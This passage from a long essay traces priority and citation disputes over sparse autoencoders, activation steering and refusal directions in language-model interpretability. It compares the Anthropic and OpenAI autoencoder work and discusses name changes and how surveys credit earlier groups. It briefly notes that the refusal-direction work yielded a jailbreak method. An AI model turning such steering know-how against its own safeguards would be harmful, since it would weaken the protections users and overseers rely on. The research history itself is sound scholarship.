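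Anthropic's team trained three autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, about halfway through the model. The largest had 34 million directions. They kept the L1 penalty but multiplied each coefficient by the length of its direction:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁‖d₁‖ + c₂‖d₂‖ + …)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary. Without the lengths, the autoencoder could halve the penalty on a coefficient without changing the reconstruction, by halving the coefficient and doubling its direction.

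OpenAI's team worked on GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million directions, and dropped the L1 penalty. Their autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation and sets the others to zero, an idea they took from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey:

c = TopK(E(x − d))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the triangle of features, the activation (2, 0) gives readings of 2, −1 and −1. With k at 1, the TopK autoencoder keeps the 2 and reconstructs the activation exactly, whereas the L1 penalty at α = 1 reduced the coefficient to 1.5. TopK therefore avoids the underestimation that Sharkey had worried about. However, k is the same for every input, so if A and B are both present, an autoencoder with k at 1 has to drop one of them.

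OpenAI's team also put much of their effort into reducing the number of dead units, which never become active. About 65% of Anthropic's 34 million units were dead, leaving some 12 million in use. OpenAI reported 7% dead, leaving about 15 million in use from a dictionary less than half the size. The comparison is rough because the two models are different, but it suggests that OpenAI had the better training recipe. Their reconstructions were still far from perfect. GPT-4 running on them performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

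Anthropic's article is mostly about what the features mean. It describes features for deception, bugs in code and the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. OpenAI's paper has fewer such examples and more on how reconstruction improves with size. It also introduces several new ways to measure the quality of an autoencoder.

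Gao's group cited Anthropic's article within 16 days of its publication. They used it to illustrate the problem of dead units, since only 12 million of its 34 million directions were live, which was a pointed but fair citation. ICLR, which published the group's paper in 2025, would not have required any comparison, because Anthropic's article had no peer review. Anthropic's article came out too early to cite OpenAI's paper, but its team tried TopK and reported on it in the June 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. This overlap doesn't seem to have led to a public dispute either, although the companies are direct competitors.

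### Why some overlaps became disputes

Prior contact explains very little about whether teams stayed on good terms. The autoencoder teams of 2023 were in close contact and did. Zou and Arditi had discussed representation engineering before the refusal post and still fell out over it. The large companies also had ties in 2024. OpenAI researchers had commented on Anthropic's 2023 draft, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, had moved to Anthropic by the time it came out.

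Venue looks like a more promising explanation, since both arguments took place under forum posts. Critics can object there within hours, whereas arXiv has no comment section. Some of the difference may therefore be that outsiders don't see disputes over preprints, because an academic who finds a citation missing usually sends an email. But Cunningham's group had posted its results on the same forum for months without a quarrel over credit.

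Timing best fits the pattern of which overlaps led to disputes. The four without a dispute (Cunningham and Bricken, Turner and Li, Todd and Hendel, and the two companies) were between 1 and 24 days apart, using the forum date for Turner. The weight-editing paper that Hendrycks wanted Turner to discuss was five months old, and Zou's was nearly seven months old when Arditi posted. Groups that publish within a month of each other can each believe they made the discovery independently, and neither has much reason to feel ignored. After five months, the earlier group expects the later one to have read its paper.

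But a long gap is not enough to start a dispute. Yun and colleagues preceded the autoencoder papers by two and a half years, and those papers cited them only briefly, yet nobody seems to have complained in public. In the steering and refusal threads, the critics thought a post had omitted or played down a paper its readers needed to know about. Timing matters mainly because it determines whether such an omission looks excusable.

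Even this explanation is tentative, because there were only two disputes and Hendrycks was central to both. There might have been no public disputes if he had not been reading LessWrong.

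## Who is cited now, and which names survived

By 2026, papers on language models routinely cited the main works from all three cases, but the authors, titles and dates they gave for those works varied. Some of the variation comes from carelessness and some from changes the original groups made. It affects credit because most readers encounter a discovery as a surname and a year in someone else's paper.

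### One paper, two first authors

The EleutherAI group's autoencoder paper is known by two surnames, Cunningham and Huben. The preprint lists Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs first, with a note that they contributed equally, followed by Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey. The NeurIPS workshop listed them in the same order. In the ICLR proceedings, the order is Huben, Cunningham, Riggs (under the name Logan Smith), Ewart and Sharkey, which moves Huben from fourth place to first and Ewart from joint first to fourth.

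None of these records explains the change. arXiv's log shows that Huben uploaded the preprint by Cunningham and colleagues, so he may also have filled in the conference's form and entered the names in an order that nobody thought much about. Or the group may have changed the order on purpose, for example to reflect who did the revisions.

Researchers usually copy references from websites, and the websites differ. ML Anthology, which collects machine learning papers, lists Huben first in its reference for the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. arXiv's page lists "Hoagy Cunningham and 4 other authors". The bibliography dblp has the conference paper under Huben's name, and an older copy of dblp has a separate entry for the preprint under Cunningham's. Researchers who copy from arXiv therefore write "Cunningham et al., 2023", and those who copy from the proceedings write "Huben et al., 2024".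 Both citations omit Ewart's name, although the preprint lists his contribution as equal to Cunningham's.

Further citation variants have appeared since. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists Huben's name and the ICLR venue but gives the date as October 2023, seven months before the conference. The same reference list gives that month for Anthropic's article, so a reader can't tell that the preprint came out 19 days earlier. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reduces the five authors to "Cunningham, H. and Sharkey, L." It also credits Conjecture's interim report to Sharkey alone, omitting Dan Braun and Beren Millidge.

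### What citation counts can show

The obvious way to measure credit is to count citations, but anyone who does so has to decide which references are to the same work. Later papers and articles cite five of the works in these ways:

| Work | Forms in later reference lists and texts |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI group's autoencoder paper | Cunningham et al., 2023; Huben et al., 2024; Huben et al., October 2023; Cunningham and Sharkey, 2023 |
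| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Bricken et al., 2023; Bricken, 2023 |
| Turner's steering paper | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*; *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* |
| Contrastive activation addition | Rimsky et al., 2024; Panickssery et al. |
| *Representation Engineering* | Zou et al., 2023; Zou et al., 2025 |

An index such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar has to match these forms automatically. The autoencoder paper should be fairly easy because both versions have the same title, though *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) inserts the word "linguistic" into it. Turner's paper is harder because its title changed. If an index fails to match two forms, it splits the citations between two entries, and each entry makes the paper look less influential than it is. An index can also overcount. *High-Dimensional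 Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists *Representation Engineering* twice, dated 2023 and 2025, so a naive count would give Zou's group two citations from one paper.

Citing authors also have no journal or conference to name for articles that exist only on a website. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* gives the venue of *Towards Monosemanticity* as "Anthropic Research", while *Prototype Language Models* (2026) calls it a "Transformer Circuits (Anthropic) article". Anthropic's 2024 article by Templeton and colleagues reached arXiv only in May 2026, two years after it appeared on the web. Until then, an index built from arXiv and publishers' records would have had no entry for the article and nowhere to record its citations. Hendrycks's rule of going by arXiv dates would now place it almost two years after OpenAI's paper on the same subject,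 although it was published 16 days before that paper.

Forum posts get the fewest citations. Researchers who cite Turner's group normally cite the preprint, so the May 2023 post gets few citations, but the credit still goes to Turner and his co-authors. Conjecture's report was not followed by a preprint with the same authors. Braun and Millidge were not on the EleutherAI group's preprint, so a researcher who cites only that preprint credits Sharkey but not them.

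A count also treats every citation alike. Paper Digest, a service that ranks conference papers, placed Arditi and colleagues 15th among the most influential papers of NeurIPS 2024 in its March 2026 edition. This is good evidence that many researchers have used or discussed the refusal direction, but much weaker evidence that they accept the claim in the title, because papers that dispute the claim also have to cite the paper. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, for example, contradicts the claim in its own title. Zou's paper covers honesty, emotion, power-seeking, jailbreaks and more, so researchers can cite it for reasons unrelated to who first steered a model. A high total for either paper would not settle the disputes over credit.

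### Origin stories for sparse autoencoders

Surveys matter more than single citations because newcomers read them first and often copy their references. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided the history into three stages. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic first studied individual neurons. In late 2023, "Anthropic advanced transformer interpretability" by training sparse autoencoders on small models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to their commercial models.

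For the second stage, the survey cites Cunningham's preprint along with Anthropic's article, as though both were Anthropic's work. None of the preprint's five authors worked there at the time, but Cunningham did by the time of the survey, which may explain the mistake. Shu and colleagues also wrote that later researchers, building on Anthropic's success, applied autoencoders to models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, but Cunningham's group had already used Pythia-70M in the preprint. The survey therefore moves that group's main experiment to 2024 and credits it to other people.

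Conjecture's report and the 2021 paper by Yun's group are both missing from this history. Shu and colleagues explained that they had limited space and wanted to cover only milestones for mainstream language models. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving out a toy experiment and a dictionary for BERT, but not for the errors about Cunningham's paper. The survey does credit Sharkey elsewhere, citing a 2024 work by Wright and Sharkey for what it calls "shrinkage bias", the tendency of L1 penalties to underestimate features. Sharkey had already raised this problem in a comment under Conjecture's report, but nobody was likely to cite that comment.

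The forum report gets more credit in a review that Sharkey led. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites four works for the use of dictionary learning on superposition: one by Elhage and co-authors, Conjecture's report, the EleutherAI group's paper and Anthropic's article. This list is close to the order of events and gives a forum post the same credit as a conference paper. Sharkey had an obvious interest in including the post, but he was also one of the few people who knew the sequence first-hand. The review cites his own group's paper under Huben's name and shortens Anthropic's 24 authors to "Bricken, 2023".

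The review by Sharkey and colleagues still gives Yun's group very little credit. It cites the 2021 paper only for the suggestion that a model's representations may span several layers. The citation is fair, since Yun's group fitted one dictionary to many layers at once, but a reader would not learn from it that the group had used dictionary learning on a transformer before any of the four works. The omission is harder to excuse here than in Shu's survey, because the review has a section on dictionary learning in general, not only on autoencoders, and Yun's paper has the term in its title.

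Goodfire's article follows a similar order to the review, citing Conjecture's report first, then Cunningham's preprint, then Anthropic's article. Olah, who works at Anthropic, linked recent progress on superposition to four groups of authors in *The Next Five Hurdles*, a short note on what remained to be done: Bricken's, Cunningham's, Templeton's and Gao's. He made no distinction between his own company's work and other people's, though he was not writing a history.

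People further from the field are more likely to know the 2024 work than any of its predecessors. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper on what it would mean to read beliefs and desires from a model, suggests that the best-known work with sparse autoencoders is Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic promoted the study as "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model". A study of a product that people use, promoted with that phrase, was always going to reach more people than a result about apostrophes in Pythia-70M.

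### Nanda's reading list

Neel Nanda has influenced what newcomers read as much as any survey has. In 2024 he published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* as a forum post. He said it was for people with limited time who want to catch up with the field quickly. He warned that he was "deliberately not following academic norms like necessarily citing the first paper", that he was biased towards recent work, and that he had shamelessly recommended his own papers.

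In his list, Nanda calls *Towards Monosemanticity* "the foundational work in applying SAEs to models to find interpretable features". He recommends reading all of it, and praises the writing and the practical tips on training. His section on sparse autoencoders recommends seven other papers, but doesn't include Cunningham's preprint, Conjecture's report or Yun's paper. Four of the eight papers in the section came from Nanda's team or from people he mentored through MATS, which fits his warning.

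Nanda's choice of Anthropic's article makes sense for a reader who wants to train an autoencoder, because the article explains the method at length and gives much more advice than the preprint does. It makes less sense as an account of the evidence. His main criticism of the article is that Anthropic studied only a one-layer model, where it isn't very surprising that features behave like directions. He reassures readers that "future work" shows the results hold up, and points to papers further down the list. But Cunningham's group had reported features in models with 6 and 24 layers before Anthropic's article came out, and Anthropic's team had cited that work in answer to the same worry.

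On steering, the list starts with Turner's activation addition, which Nanda considers the conceptually simplest version. He describes Li's inference-time intervention as "parallel work". *Representation Engineering* comes next, and he calls it "a nice distillation of the ideas" that applied them to more realistic settings. Zou and Hendrycks would probably not accept "distillation", since Hendrycks had argued that Turner's post was less new than it looked. The list omits Subramani's 2022 paper and contrastive activation addition.

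Nanda is more modest about the refusal paper, which he supervised. He writes that his group obtained the result "by applying existing techniques". Zou's side had wanted this acknowledged in April 2024, and Nanda's wording is plainer than anything in the NeurIPS abstract, where Arditi's group calls the jailbreak method novel. He could be plain because he was writing for newcomers choosing what to read, who have no reason to care whether the techniques are new, while a conference referee may mark a paper down for using existing ones.

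The effect of such a list is hard to measure. Nanda later estimated in a comment that he had spent five to ten hours on it, and he thought many newcomers had read it. He also wrote that it badly needed an update. He never presented it as a history, and a reader who takes "foundational" to mean "first" has ignored his warning. Many will still make that mistake, because few people check who discovered a method first once they have learned to use it.

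### Sparse autoencoder and dictionary learning

Researchers have used both names for the autoencoder work from the start. Bricken and colleagues put "dictionary learning" in their title and "a sparse autoencoder" in the sentence below it. A January 2025 Anthropic bulletin titled *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques* also used both, opening with improvements to "how we train sparse autoencoders and crosscoders".

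The older term, "dictionary learning", may have lasted because it also covers methods other than autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input. A transcoder, a later relative, takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, and a crosscoder can reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. Neither is strictly an autoencoder, but both learn a dictionary of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues therefore used "sparse dictionary learning" for the whole family and "sparse autoencoder" for one member of it. They also preferred to call the units of a dictionary "latents", because researchers use "feature" for several different things.

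The name used for the method has some effect on who gets credit. A survey of sparse autoencoders can correctly leave out the 2021 paper from Yun's group, which computed its coefficients with an iterative algorithm and never trained an encoder. A history of dictionary learning, the broader term, has to start at least as early as Olshausen and Field. The research of 2023 is now usually described as work on sparse autoencoders, which makes it look less connected to earlier work than it was.

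### Three names for steering

"Activation steering" has been the most successful name for the practice. It appears in the titles of *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), as well as the paper that listed Zou's group twice. This is a small sample, and papers with other titles are easy to miss. One advantage of the name is that it isn't associated with any one group, since each of the four groups of 2023 had promoted some other name.

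Turner's group moved from "activation addition", the name of its method, to "activation engineering", which it offered as the name of a field. The first name persists in reference lists. *Sweep Less, Steer More* and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* cite the paper by its current title, but *Steer Like the LLM* and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) still use the old one, which ends with "Without Optimization". Turner's group had dropped that distinction from the title by 2024.

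"Representation engineering" survives mainly as an umbrella term, often alongside one of the other names. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) introduces "activation engineering", citing Turner's group, as "also called Representation Engineering", citing Zou's. It treats steering vectors as one family of methods within the field. This credits both groups, but it also equates two different programmes. Zou's group also read concepts from a model and fine-tuned it, which Turner's group did not do.

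The umbrella term can also make later work appear to come first. *REVEAL* (2026) has a section headed "Representation Engineering and Activation Steering". It begins with Zou's framework, which "systematizes" the subject, and continues with "representative studies" by Li's group, Turner's group and others. Li and Turner both published before Zou, but a reader who didn't check the months would assume that they had worked within Zou's framework. Nanda gave the opposite order, describing Zou's group as summarising ideas that Turner and Li had already introduced. The dates support Nanda's order, though Nanda's word "distillation" is somewhat unfair to a paper with so many experiments of its own.

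Later papers still credit Subramani's group more than Yun's. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* and *Steer Like the LLM* both cite the group's 2022 paper. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) also cites it, naming it before Turner's and Rimsky's. One likely reason is that the Subramani paper's title contains "steering vectors", so anyone who looks up the term's origin will find it. A search for "sparse autoencoder" would not lead to Yun's paper.

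### Refusal directions and activation patching

The term "refusal direction" quickly became standard. Rimsky had made a refusal vector in 2023, and Nanda's reading list still uses "refusal vector", but by 2025 "refusal direction" was familiar enough to use without explanation in the title of *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Researchers who found several directions, or whole cones of them, reject Arditi's word "single" but still describe their results in terms of refusal directions.

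"Activation patching" is an older term, and its usage is much more confused. It usually means running a model on two similar prompts, copying an activation from one run into the other and checking how the output changes. Nanda's example uses two unfinished sentences, identical except for the athlete's name, about which sport Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth play. If copying one component's activation from the Jordan run into the Ruth run changes the answer from baseball to basketball, that component probably carries information about the athlete's sport. Nanda listed causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions, causal tracing and resample ablations as other names for the technique, and complained that researchers couldn't agree on what to call things. Cunningham and colleagues had used two of these names together, describing activation patching as a form of causal mediation analysis.

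Da Silva and colleagues used "activation patching" more broadly, for replacing or updating a model's activations with another vector. They tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models and wrote both as cases of one formula:

h′ = αh + λv

When α is 0 and λ is 1, the formula replaces the activation h with the vector v, as Hendel's group did with task vectors. When α is 1, it adds v to h, as Todd's group did with function vectors. Steering also adds a vector to the activation, so by this definition all four steering groups of 2023 were doing activation patching.

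Mathematically, every patch is an addition of some vector, because replacing an activation h with a new one is the same as adding the difference between the two. In patching, researchers usually compute a new difference for each pair of prompts to find out which parts of the model matter, while in steering they usually compute one vector and add it to many inputs to change what the model writes.

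The broad definition also changes who counts as a predecessor. Da Silva and colleagues cited Jesse Vig and co-authors' 2020 work for activation patching and put it first among the methods for changing a model's behaviour. Under the narrower name, accounts of steering language models usually begin with Subramani in 2022 or Turner in 2023. Vig and co-authors were trying to locate the source of gender bias in language models, so their work belongs more to the history of the operation than to the history of steering.

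### Changed surnames and new jobs

Nina Rimsky changed her surname to Panickssery while her papers were in peer review. The refusal preprint by Arditi and colleagues, from June 2024, lists her as Nina Rimsky, of Anthropic, and the NeurIPS proceedings list her as Nina Panickssery in the same place. *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites her under both surnames in its bibliography. She was among the first to work on both steering and refusal, but a reader who doesn't know the two names belong to one person would think two researchers had each done half of her work.

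Several people in these cases went on to jobs at the large AI companies, which may have been worth more to them than citations. Cunningham is the clearest example. In 2023 he was asking forum readers for research money, and by May 2024 he was one of 22 authors on Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Trenton Bricken was another. He and Cunningham had each been first author on one of the two papers of autumn 2023, and within eight months they were publishing together. Monte MacDiarmid, who co-wrote Turner's steering paper, was also among the 22. Turner joined Google DeepMind.

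Cunningham's later work is less visible in citations. He is 11th in the author list of the Claude study, so a reference to "Templeton et al." doesn't show his name. He co-wrote Anthropic's January 2025 bulletin on training autoencoders, and dblp lists him as one of several dozen authors on another paper from that year. MATS, a training programme with good reason to keep its own participant's name at the front, still presents the preprint by Cunningham and colleagues on its website as the work of its fellow Hoagy Cunningham, with the authors in their original order.

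Sharkey was recognized in another way, through a review he led that cites Conjecture's forum report. Its 29 authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and elsewhere, include many of the people best placed to judge that report. Among them are Nanda, members of both groups that had found task and function vectors, and Stephen Casper, who had complained about the community's habit of reinventing things. The review appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in September 2025.
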